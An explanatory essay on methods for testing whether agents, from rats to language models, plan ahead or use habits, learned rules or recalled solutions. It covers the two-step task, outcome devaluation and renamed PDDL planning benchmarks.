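Even a very capable agent will probably fall short of the theorem's standard on some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep to one failure rate at every depth, at least if it always makes the same choice for a given state and goal, because errors compound. If an agent achieves some goal 90% as often as the best possible agent, it will achieve that goal seven times in a row at most 48% as often. This weakens Richens and colleagues' conclusion that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an extremely accurate model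 if it handles deep enough goals. Their mathematics is correct, but such an agent's failure rate will rise as the goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They use bets whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability. When they are, the guarantee is tighter, with an error of at most about 0.055 for 25 tries with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. But the evaluator must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, which is reasonable in a simulator but much harder on a live website.

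The researchers illustrated the method by running an agent in a maze of 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent had accurate information about only parts of the maze, so a test that used only those parts would have made it look competent everywhere.

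An observer can learn much less about an agent's model from its failures than from its successes. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Suppose the robot keeps walking to the desk when the key is in the cupboard. The observer can't tell from these failures alone whether the robot has the wrong information about the key or has the right information and plans badly.

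### When the goal is unknown too

So far, the observer has known the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the third side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, but not the agent's goal or how rationally the agent pursues it. They represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. They use "planner" to mean any function from reward functions to policies. A planner in this sense need not search, predict anything or even use the reward function.

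The same policy then has many explanations. Suppose the robot goes to the cupboard and then through the door.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sensible: finds the actions that earn the most reward overall | Getting through the door |
| Indifferent: produces this policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
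| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
| Reversed: treats reward as something to minimise | The sensible pair's reward with its sign changed |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the robot for longer cannot distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate.

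Choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour does not reliably exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A program can run the simplest pair to obtain the policy, and a few more lines will turn the policy into an indifferent planner with zero reward. This degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. The same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because a program can recognise a policy wrapped up as a pair and run it directly.

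They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because human irrationality is complex. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what that person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The argument seems weaker for a robot with a simple search procedure and a simple goal, where the sensible pair may be as short as any other. Even then, the pairs would tie on simplicity, so simplicity would not favour the sensible one.

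The result rules out inferring from behaviour alone both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. It does not show that observers can never tell lookahead from habit, because "planner" is used so broadly here that the indifferent planner could be two stored rules or could contain a full tree search with a built-in goal. A common argument for planning is that an agent's actions fit its goal so well that it must have chosen them as means to that end. Given the result, this argument needs independent grounds for saying what the goal is. An evaluator who sets the task can at least measure success against it, which is all that the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires.

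Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining an agent's algorithm may settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. One possible program estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she will probably win. Another estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls because she will probably lose, and she wants to lose in order to charm him. Anyone who can read the code can tell the two programs apart, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A neural network's activations have no labels, so an investigator must first establish what they represent.

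## Choosing a task on which planners and non-planners act differently

An evaluator who cannot read an agent's internals can still look for a task on which a planner and a non-planner would act differently. Psychologists have designed such tasks for animals for decades. A rat that presses a lever may be predicting that food will follow, or it may press out of habit because pressing has produced food before.

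### Changing the value of an outcome

The traditional test is outcome devaluation, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* An animal learns that the left lever delivers pellets of one flavour and the right lever pellets of another. The experimenters then make one flavour unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, away from the levers. Finally, they let the animal press the levers again without delivering any food.

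A model-based animal predicts which flavour each lever brings, so it should avoid the lever for the spoiled one. A model-free animal has only a stored value for each lever, and nothing has happened at the levers to change those values, so it should press both as before. The experimenters withhold the food because a model-free animal that got a spoiled pellet after a press could lower that lever's stored value. They use two levers because illness might make the animal less willing to press anything.

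Animals usually pass this test at first but can fail it after long training. Researchers interpret this as a shift from planning to habit, which would mean that the same animal can press the same lever for different reasons at different stages of training. The test is limited because it yields only a few informative choices per animal and requires the animal to predict the result of just one action.

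### Two steps and a rare transition

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that yields informative choices throughout an experiment. The player first chooses between two options, A and B, and arrives in one of two states, a or b. There the player chooses between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money.

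```
A ── 70% ──> state a        B ── 70% ──> state b
  └─ 30% ──> state b          └─ 30% ──> state a
```

These transition probabilities stay fixed, but the chances of a payout drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose the player chooses A, a rare transition leads to b, and a reward follows. Suppose too that all values were 0.5 beforehand and that the learning rate α is 0.5, so each result moves a value halfway towards it. A model-free player credits the reward (r = 1) to the first action it took:

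Q(A) = (1 − α) × 0.5 + α × r = 0.75

The value of B is still 0.5, so this player should choose A again. A model-based player raises the value of state b to 0.75, and then computes the value of each first choice from where it tends to lead:

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The reward came after A, but B is the better way to get back to b, so this player should switch.

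The next table extends the sum to all four kinds of trial, assuming that each state has only one option. (With two, the untried option would keep the state's value at 0.5 after a trial without reward.) It also assumes that the player picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5 × (Q(A) − Q(B)))), so a larger gap in value makes the choice more predictable.

| After choosing A | Model-free Q(A), Q(B) | Chance of repeating A | Model-based Q(A), Q(B) | Chance of repeating A |
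|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 78% | 0.675, 0.575 | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 78% | 0.575, 0.675 | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | 22% | 0.325, 0.425 | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | 22% | 0.425, 0.325 | 62% |

The model-free player responds only to the reward, whereas for the model-based player a rare transition reverses the reward's effect. Statisticians call this reversal an interaction between reward and transition, and many researchers have treated it as the signature of planning.

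Daw and colleagues tested 17 people over 201 trials each and found both patterns. Participants repeated rewarded choices more often overall, but the interaction was also clearly present. When the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight on the model-based strategy was 39%.

People whose behaviour looks model-free may often have misunderstood the task. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* describes earlier work in which people relied mostly on model-based strategies after hearing a cover story that explained every element of the task.

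A planner can also look model-free if it chooses whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) consider a player who uses a model to choose a sequence, such as "left, then left", and carries it out without looking at the state in between. If a reward follows a rare transition, this player learns only that the sequence was rewarded, and repeats it. Morris and Cushman separated this kind of planning from model-free choice by replacing win-or-nothing rewards with graded ones from −5 to 5. They found that people both planned over sequences and made model-free choices of single actions. Similarly, a language-model agent that writes out all its commands in advance might look model-free in the original task even though it had compared several command sequences.

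### When planning earns nothing

In the original two-step task, planning hardly improves the player's score, so you can't tell from the score whether the player is planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-free agent and a model-based agent, each with the settings that earned it the most reward. The model-free agent got a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that chose randomly at the first step and learned only which second-step options gave rewards.

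Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, traced this to five features of the task:

- The chances of a payout are too similar for the first choice to matter much.
- They drift so slowly that stored values can keep up.
- Rare transitions often send a planner to the state it was trying to avoid.
- Each state has two options, so even the worse state often has a decent one.
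- A single win or loss is weak evidence about how good an option is.

Changing any one of these five features strengthened the relation between planning and reward only a little, but changing all five made it about 230 times as strong in simulations.

In their redesigned task, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. The player collects points on the planet, and the number available changes over time. A model-based player who does well on the red planet should then prefer the red-bound ship in both pairs, but a model-free player learns about each pair separately.

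The researchers gave about 400 people either the original or the new task. The median weight on model-based control was 0.27 in the original and 0.48 in the new version. The correlation between that weight and reward was 0.10 in the original and 0.55 in the new version. People seem to plan more when planning earns them more reward, although Kool and colleagues note that the predictable transitions or the negative scores might have caused the change instead. So an AI agent being tested may be able to plan but not do so on a task where planning brings no benefit.

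### How a model-free agent can show the signature

Akam and colleagues also gave planning an advantage, with a simpler change to the task. They raised the probability of the common transition to 0.8, left only one option in each state, and set the reward probabilities at 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, swapping them every 50 trials. The model-free agent now got a reward on 59.4% of trials and the model-based agent on 64.9%, close to the 68% that an agent would get if it always knew which state was better.

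But the model-free agent now showed the supposed signature of planning too, even though its learning rule ignored the transition. The cause was what the agent had learned before the trial. A first choice is correct if it usually leads to the better state. A correct choice produces a common transition and a reward 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), while an incorrect choice does so 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). A rare transition and a reward follow a correct choice 4% of the time and an incorrect choice 16% of the time.

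The agent's choice is therefore correct more often on rewarded common trials than on rewarded rare ones. If the agent chooses correctly on 60% of all trials, its choice is correct on 86% of rewarded common trials but only 27% of rewarded rare trials. When a model-free agent chooses correctly, it usually already values that action well above the alternative, so it is likely to repeat the choice. Grouping trials by transition and reward thus also groups them by how strongly the agent already preferred the action it chose.

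A statistical correction can remove this effect. Researchers usually analyse repeated choices with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the log odds of repeating a choice. Akam and colleagues tested a version with an added term for whether the choice was correct:

log odds of repeating = b₀ + b₁(reward) + b₂(transition) + b₃(reward × transition) + b₄(correct)

Without the last term, b₃ was significantly above zero for the model-free agent. Adding the term made b₃ indistinguishable from zero for that agent. For the model-based agent, b₃ fell by about a third but remained clearly positive. When the reward probabilities drifted instead of switching, the correction had to include how much better the correct choice was.

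This problem is easy to introduce by accident. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that relatively small changes to the design could make purely model-free agents show the interaction. In the redesigned task of Kool and colleagues, simple counts of repeated choices no longer separated the strategies cleanly either. The researchers had to fit full models of both strategies to each person's sequence of choices, and in simulations the recovered weight between the strategies correlated only 0.68 with the true weight.

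### Rules that imitate planning

The correction does not help with an agent that has learned a better rule. In the modified task, the place where a reward appears is a good clue to the next choice. Akam and colleagues built a "reward-as-cue" agent that learns, by model-free methods, what to do after each of the four possible results:

- after a reward in a, or no reward in b, choose A;
- after a reward in b, or no reward in a, choose B.

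If this agent chooses A, lands in b and gets a reward, it switches to B, as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. Following the rule strictly earns a reward on about 60% of trials in the modified task, slightly more than the ordinary model-free agent earns. An evaluator can still distinguish this agent from a model-based one, because only the last trial affects its choice, while a model-based agent's choices reflect several earlier trials, with less weight on older ones.

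Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" agent does not have this weakness. It assumes that at any time one of the two states is the good one, and it keeps a running estimate of which. Suppose it gives each state a 0.5 probability of being the good one and then gets a reward in b. A reward there has a probability of 0.8 if b is the good state and 0.2 if a is, so the probability that b is good rises to 0.8. The agent lowers this to about 0.79 because the good state might have changed since, and then follows a fixed rule of choosing B whenever b is probably good.

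This agent did about as well as the model-based agent, and its choices showed the same interaction, with the same gradual fading over earlier trials. The researchers could still tell the two agents apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had simulated 100,000 trials for each agent, while a person in the original experiment does about 200.

The latent-state agent draws a sensible conclusion about the world and then acts on a cached policy. It never evaluates what A or B would lead to, so it would be false to claim that it looks ahead. Akam and colleagues think this strategy doesn't explain most human results, because people do few trials and are told in advance how the task works. They are less sure about people who have practised a lot. After extensive training, people keep making apparently model-based choices even while doing a distracting second task, which might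 mean that they are following a learned rule instead of planning. AI agents often have far more practice than these people did.

### Reversing the transitions

The imitating rules work because A usually leads to a throughout the task. If A sometimes switches to leading mostly to b, the rule "reward in b, so choose B" becomes wrong. The redesign by Kool and colleagues doesn't prevent imitation in this way, because each ship always flies to the same planet. A player could still learn to pick the ships that fly to the red planet after a good result there.

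Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, gave mice a task with reversing transitions. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, then a left or right port lit up and might deliver water. From time to time, the researchers changed which side was more likely to deliver water, which side each first choice usually led to, or both. Over 400 sessions, 17 mice learned to track the better first choice, making it 68% of the time by the end of a block between changes. They behaved very differently from mice in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that the fixed version encouraged another strategy.

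Reversals also change which behavior indicates planning. A planner that must keep learning where its actions lead treats a common transition as evidence that its choice leads where it expected. In simulations of this task, the model-based agent therefore tended to repeat a choice after any common transition, and the interaction between reward and transition mattered less. The mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward and after a common transition, but the interaction on the last trial was indistinguishable from zero. Someone who looked only for that interaction would have concluded that the mice did not plan. The model that fitted best combined both strategies with forgetting and a tendency to repeat actions.

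The researchers also found evidence in the brain. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted which state an action would lead to. Interfering with this region disrupted updates to model-based strategies, but not the simple reinforcement of rewarded actions.

Reversals make imitation harder but don't rule it out. There are only two sets of transitions and two possible good states, so an agent could track all four combinations and store the right action for each. A mouse may be unlikely to learn this in a few weeks, but a neural network that trains on millions of reversals could well learn it.

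### Networks that show the signature

A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to pass the two-step test through model-free training. In one experiment, researchers trained such a network on many short episodes. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, but which second-step state was better varied at random. The network received its last action and reward as inputs, and its choices showed the full model-based pattern.

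The latent-state rule explains the result at least as well as planning does. Because the transitions never changed, the rule "if b is more likely to give a reward, choose B" worked in every episode, and training could store it in the weights. The network had to work out within each episode which state was better, but not where its actions led. The use of a model-free algorithm to train the network also doesn't show whether it learned to plan, because the strategy a network learns can differ from the algorithm that trained it.

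In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the two-step task as text to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They ran the task 200 times, for 20 rounds each. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice after finding treasure through a rare transition, and more likely to repeat it after a rare transition without treasure. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach.

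Their version of the task allows an even simpler explanation than the latent-state rule. The first choice was between a spaceship to planet X and a spaceship to planet Y, so each option included the name of the planet it usually led to. A model would produce both results if it tends to choose the name that last appeared near "treasures" and avoid the one that last appeared near "junk". Daw and colleagues had labelled the first options with Tibetan characters that had no meaning in the task, so people had to learn where each one led.

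*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) included the two-step task in a set of seven psychology experiments for 35 language models. Larger models were more model-based, and GPT-4 scored well above the human average. In the five models also tested with prompts for written reasoning, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the model-based score by about 65%, and asking the model to identify the relevant principles first raised it by about 119%.

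Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that performance on this task can indicate how model-based a language model is, because the models that did well also had high model-based scores. This is surprising because planning brings almost no extra reward in the original task. More likely, the more capable models were better at following the instructions and learning which second-step options were rewarded, and also happened to have high model-based scores. A correlation across models of very different ability cannot distinguish these explanations.

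Another experiment found signs of model-free learning inside a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as it learned a small two-step task from the results in its prompt. They looked for temporal-difference errors, which many model-free algorithms use to update stored values:

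δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the stored value predicted. The researchers found a feature in the model's activations that correlated 0.58 with this error, and switching the feature off made the model worse at the task.

So Llama appears to use something like a model-free learning signal here, but this doesn't rule out planning. The task had no rare transitions, so a planner and a model-free learner that had learned the rewards would make the same choices. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, predicted Llama's choices better than either a version that used only immediate rewards or a rule of repeating past actions, but neither of those alternatives was a planner.

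### When the model has read about the task

People tested in a psychology laboratory have usually never heard of the two-step task, but a language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of it, including statements that planners switch after a rare transition and a reward. The model could recognise the task and copy the behaviour described for planners.

Binz and Schulz worried that GPT-3 might have memorized famous puzzles. It solved a well-known card puzzle but failed when they changed the order of the cards. They considered tasks a better test when a program generates new trials each time, and Coda-Forno and colleagues make a similar argument. But a model could still have memorized the right strategy for the spaceship task, because the two spaceships, the planets and the rare transitions are the same every time.

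For some recent models, the training data certainly includes the task. Psych-101 is a large collection of human choices from psychology experiments, and researchers used it to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trains smaller models on the same collection and lists three two-step experiments in it. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses two sets of two-step experiments from Psych-101, one with 51,500 trials from 206 people and the other with 40,000 trials from another 100.

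Centaur's developers changed the presentation of the two-step task as a central test of whether the model generalises, and Centaur did better than several other models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes what this result shows about how Centaur works. The doubt is reasonable because people's choices in this task contain the planning signature, so a model that has learned to predict those choices should reproduce it. It could do so by simulating a planner or by learning that people tend to switch after a rewarded rare transition.

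### Designing a test for a language-model agent

Suppose an agent can submit a job with either of two commands, "kestrel" and "plover". Each command sends the job to one of two servers, and the arbitrary names give no hint of which one. Only one server is working. At first, kestrel leads to server 1, plover leads to server 2, and server 1 works, so the agent learns to use kestrel.

The evaluator then announces a change and records the agent's next choice. The table compares a planner with three non-planners. The first chooses the command with the highest stored value. The second has learned to use kestrel when server 1 works and plover when server 2 works. The third switches commands after any change.

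| Change | Planner | Stored values | Rule based on the working server | Switch after any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 2 now works and server 1 does not | plover | kestrel | plover | plover |
| The two commands swap servers | plover | kestrel | kestrel | plover |
| Both changes at once | kestrel | kestrel | plover | plover |

No single row rules out all three rival explanations. The first row is essentially outcome devaluation and rules out only stored values. Swapping the servers also rules out the rule based on the working server. Only the last row detects an agent that switches whenever something changes, because the right command there is the one the agent was already using.

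The agent must not get feedback between the change and its choice, or it could discover the answer by trying a command. The evaluator should also announce separately which server works and where the commands lead. If the agent saw a log in which other users' plover jobs succeeded, it could copy them. A guesser would get all three rows right one time in eight, so the evaluator should repeat the test in fresh conversations with new names.

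An evaluator can control the comparison more tightly with a language model than with a mouse, because the evaluator can copy a conversation and change one detail. In a two-step task, the evaluator could stop after the first choice and make two copies, one with a common transition and the other with a rare one, and give both the same reward. Because the agent would have learned the same things before that point in both copies, any difference in its next choice would have to come from the transition or from randomness, which repeated runs can average out. The evaluator would therefore not need the statistical correction. The latent-state agent would still pass, so the evaluator would also have to reverse the transitions.

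With two commands and two servers, an agent could store the right answer for all four situations. With ten commands that each lead to a different one of ten servers, there are about 36 million situations, so storing an answer for each is implausible. The simple procedure of finding the command that now leads to the working server would still work, but an agent that does this is already predicting, one step ahead, what its command will lead to.

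To test whether an agent looks further ahead, the evaluator needs a task that requires it. The evaluator could give each server its own set of commands, only some of which lead to a finished job, and also change which ones do. The agent could then choose its first command correctly only by considering what it could do afterwards. Success at the ten-command version would not support a claim about planning a thirty-step software repair.

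Before testing the language model, the evaluator should write a short program for each rival and run it through the same task and analysis. Akam and colleagues did this and found that a model-free agent could show the supposed signature of planning. If a rival passes, the evaluator should change the task. If the language model fails, the evaluator should ask it which server each command now reaches and which server is working. If it answers wrongly, it may have misunderstood the announcement, and then its failure is not evidence that it cannot look ahead.

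## Renaming and enlarging problems to rule out remembered solutions

The job-server test used made-up command names so that the agent could not get the answer from the words' usual meanings. Planning researchers have similarly altered whole families of puzzles, renaming everything in a problem or making it far larger than the published examples, to see whether a language model can still solve it.

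### Problems that a program can check

Researchers usually write these puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file lists the kinds of object, the facts that can hold of them, and the actions. A task file lists the objects in one problem, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. In plain words, one Blocksworld action looks like this:

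```
put down a block
  precondition:  the hand is holding the block
  effects:       the block is on the table, with nothing on top of it
                 the hand is empty
```

A program called a plan validator can use these files to check whether a plan is valid. It doesn't need a reference answer, so it accepts any plan that works. Satisficing planning means looking for any valid plan, while optimal planning means looking for one with the fewest steps or the lowest total action weight.

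*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives an example where the two differ. A yellow block is on an orange block, a red block is on a blue block, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

```
GPT-4's plan:   unstack yellow, put down yellow,
                unstack red, put down red,
                pick up orange, stack orange on red

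shortest plan:  unstack yellow, put down yellow,
                pick up orange, stack orange on red
```

Both plans are valid, but GPT-4 moved red to the table unnecessarily, as the table rule would.

### Renaming as a test of recall

The planning researcher Drew McDermott created a domain called Mystery by giving unrelated names to the facts and actions in a problem about vehicles that carry cargo and can run out of fuel. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) did the same with Blocksworld. One version of this "Mystery Blocksworld" uses misleading names, so picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings. Only the names change, so every valid plan in the original is still valid after translation. GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names and one of 600 with random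 names.

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind these tests, explained the reasoning in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. GPT-4 could solve about 30% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and he wanted to know whether it was planning or had just become better at retrieving similar solutions. The column compares this to asking job applicants why manhole covers are round, which may once have tested reasoning but now mostly shows who has practised interview questions. When his team renamed the actions and objects, GPT-4's success rate collapsed, although such changes don't hinder standard planning programs. Kambhampati concluded that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", which people can mistake for reasoning.

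Sometimes the retrieval is visible in a model's output. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model given the disguised problems tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write actions from the original Blocksworld.

A drop in performance after renaming is usually harder to interpret, because unfamiliar names could also make a problem harder to read. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while leaving the problems otherwise unchanged. The share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. A model that can plan could make the same errors if it kept losing track of what new names such as "feast" mean. *LLMs Still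 Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) suggests giving the model a dictionary that translates the new names back into Blocksworld terms as a control. If the model can combine steps of reasoning, the dictionary should close most of the gap.

Success after renaming is therefore stronger evidence against recall than failure is for it. Kambhampati's conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4, but results from later models weakened it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The model solved 97.8% with the original names, 52.8% with the misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. The strings were newly generated in case the misleading names, which were already published, had entered the training data.

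That precaution matters more now. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of their Mystery Blocksworld sample without any planning software, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. But the disguise had been public for years, so Gemini's training data may have included it. The researchers also had another language model judge the answers against reference solutions, which is less reliable than using a validator.

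### 360 new problems

For a much harder test, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

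Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a validator checked the plan. Feedback and repeated attempts therefore cannot explain the models' successes, and luck can explain few of them across 360 problems. Three classical planners, programs that search for plans using only the PDDL files, had 30 minutes per problem.

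Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner often used for comparison. Of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 had solved 20.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems and GPT-5 fell to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

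| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original → renamed | GPT-5, original → renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 |
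| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 |
| Total | 234 | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 |

Small differences in this table mean little, since each model tried each problem only once. Gemini even did better on Transport after renaming. But the totals are enough to reject the idea that Gemini needed familiar words to find a plan. However, its reasoning became much longer on the renamed problems and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain part of the drop of 14 solved problems.

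### Recognising a puzzle in disguise

A model can still recognise a renamed puzzle by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on the renamed problems and found that it often identified the puzzle, for example recognising a problem about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. This happened consistently in the first four domains in the table, so what Gemini had learned about those puzzles in training may have helped it there.

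Corrêa and colleagues reply that Gemini never identified the other four domains, yet it lost only seven problems across them. Four of those were in Childsnack, and one was in each of the other three. The table also shows that Gemini lost seven problems in the domains it recognised, so recognition doesn't seem to have protected it from the effects of renaming. GPT-5, by contrast, lost 41% of its successes in the four domains that Gemini recognised and only 17% in the rest. This would be expected if GPT-5 relied on familiar names to recall what it knew about famous puzzles, although those puzzles may also just be harder to follow when renamed.

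The reply doesn't fully rule out recall, because a model can recognise a puzzle without writing its name. More importantly, it addresses only recall. In Childsnack and Spanner, the domains where Gemini did best, plans repeat the same few actions. A model could read an unfamiliar description, notice that collecting every spanner before going to the gate will always work, and write out a long plan without comparing it with any other.

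### Rules that survive renaming

In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often described the familiar rule of putting every block on the table and rebuilding. If the written reasoning accurately describes how Gemini chose its actions, then Gemini did not use tree search on these problems. Its success on them then also doesn't support the claim that it looked ahead, since it made no use of parts of the goal that were already in place. The competence claim still holds, because Gemini can solve large, new Blocksworld problems under any names. Corrêa and colleagues also saw general problem-solving techniques in the reasoning, so Gemini may well search in other domains.

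Outscoring a classical planner on Blocksworld is not evidence that a model searches better. The planners had to search because nobody had given them a rule for Blocksworld, and they ran out of time or memory on the largest problems. A model that follows the rule does not have this difficulty. In Sokoban, where nobody knows a simple rule that always works, the planner won 22 to 15.

A low score on large problems is hard to interpret too. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete 98% of 16-step plans but only 37% of 1,000-step plans, whether it searches or follows a rule. Miconic can be solved by a simple rule, carrying the passengers one at a time, but Gemini solved only 36 of the 45 problems. Some of those plans run to more than 1,400 steps, so occasional slips could explain the nine failures.

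Scoring by plan length should expose the table rule. Bohnet and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans with the shortest possible ones. In their main tests, each tower held at most one block that mattered for the goal, so the shortest length had a simple formula:

shortest length = 2 × (blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In one of their problems, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for problems with over 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners failed at around 25. The researchers also rewrote the puzzle as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, which disguises it more than renaming does. Gemini still found shortest plans, though it started failing at smaller problem sizes.

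So Gemini was not using the wasteful table rule here. But the formula shows that a better rule is enough, which is to uncover each goal block and then build the tower from the bottom. This rule doesn't require comparing alternatives, because no choice affects a later one. Gemini used a steady 47 or so reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, which fits this account, because the reasoning needed to search through alternatives would normally grow faster than the plan.

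Bohnet and colleagues also ran a version with two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of moves mattered more. The success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of problems that Gemini solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest plan. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the best strategy for independent towers and used a cruder one when the towers interacted. This seems to be the study's most informative result, because the simple rule and a good planner would behave differently only in this condition.

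### Two abilities behind one score

A model could also get better at writing valid plans without getting better at looking ahead. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities in the results of ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of planning question. Some are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others are about everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts are "landmarks" that must be true at some point in every successful plan, like the robot in the hall having the key.

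The researchers gave 1,040 questions to open models of up to 27 billion parameters, under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and working with scratch files in an agent program. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In the version that fitted best, each model had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, each question had two difficulties, b₁ and b₂, and the chance of a correct answer was

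P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Because the two parts multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model that is two units above a question's first difficulty and two below its second has a 0.88 × 0.12, or roughly 10%, chance of answering correctly. It would have a 50% chance if the abilities added up, but an additive version fitted the data worse.

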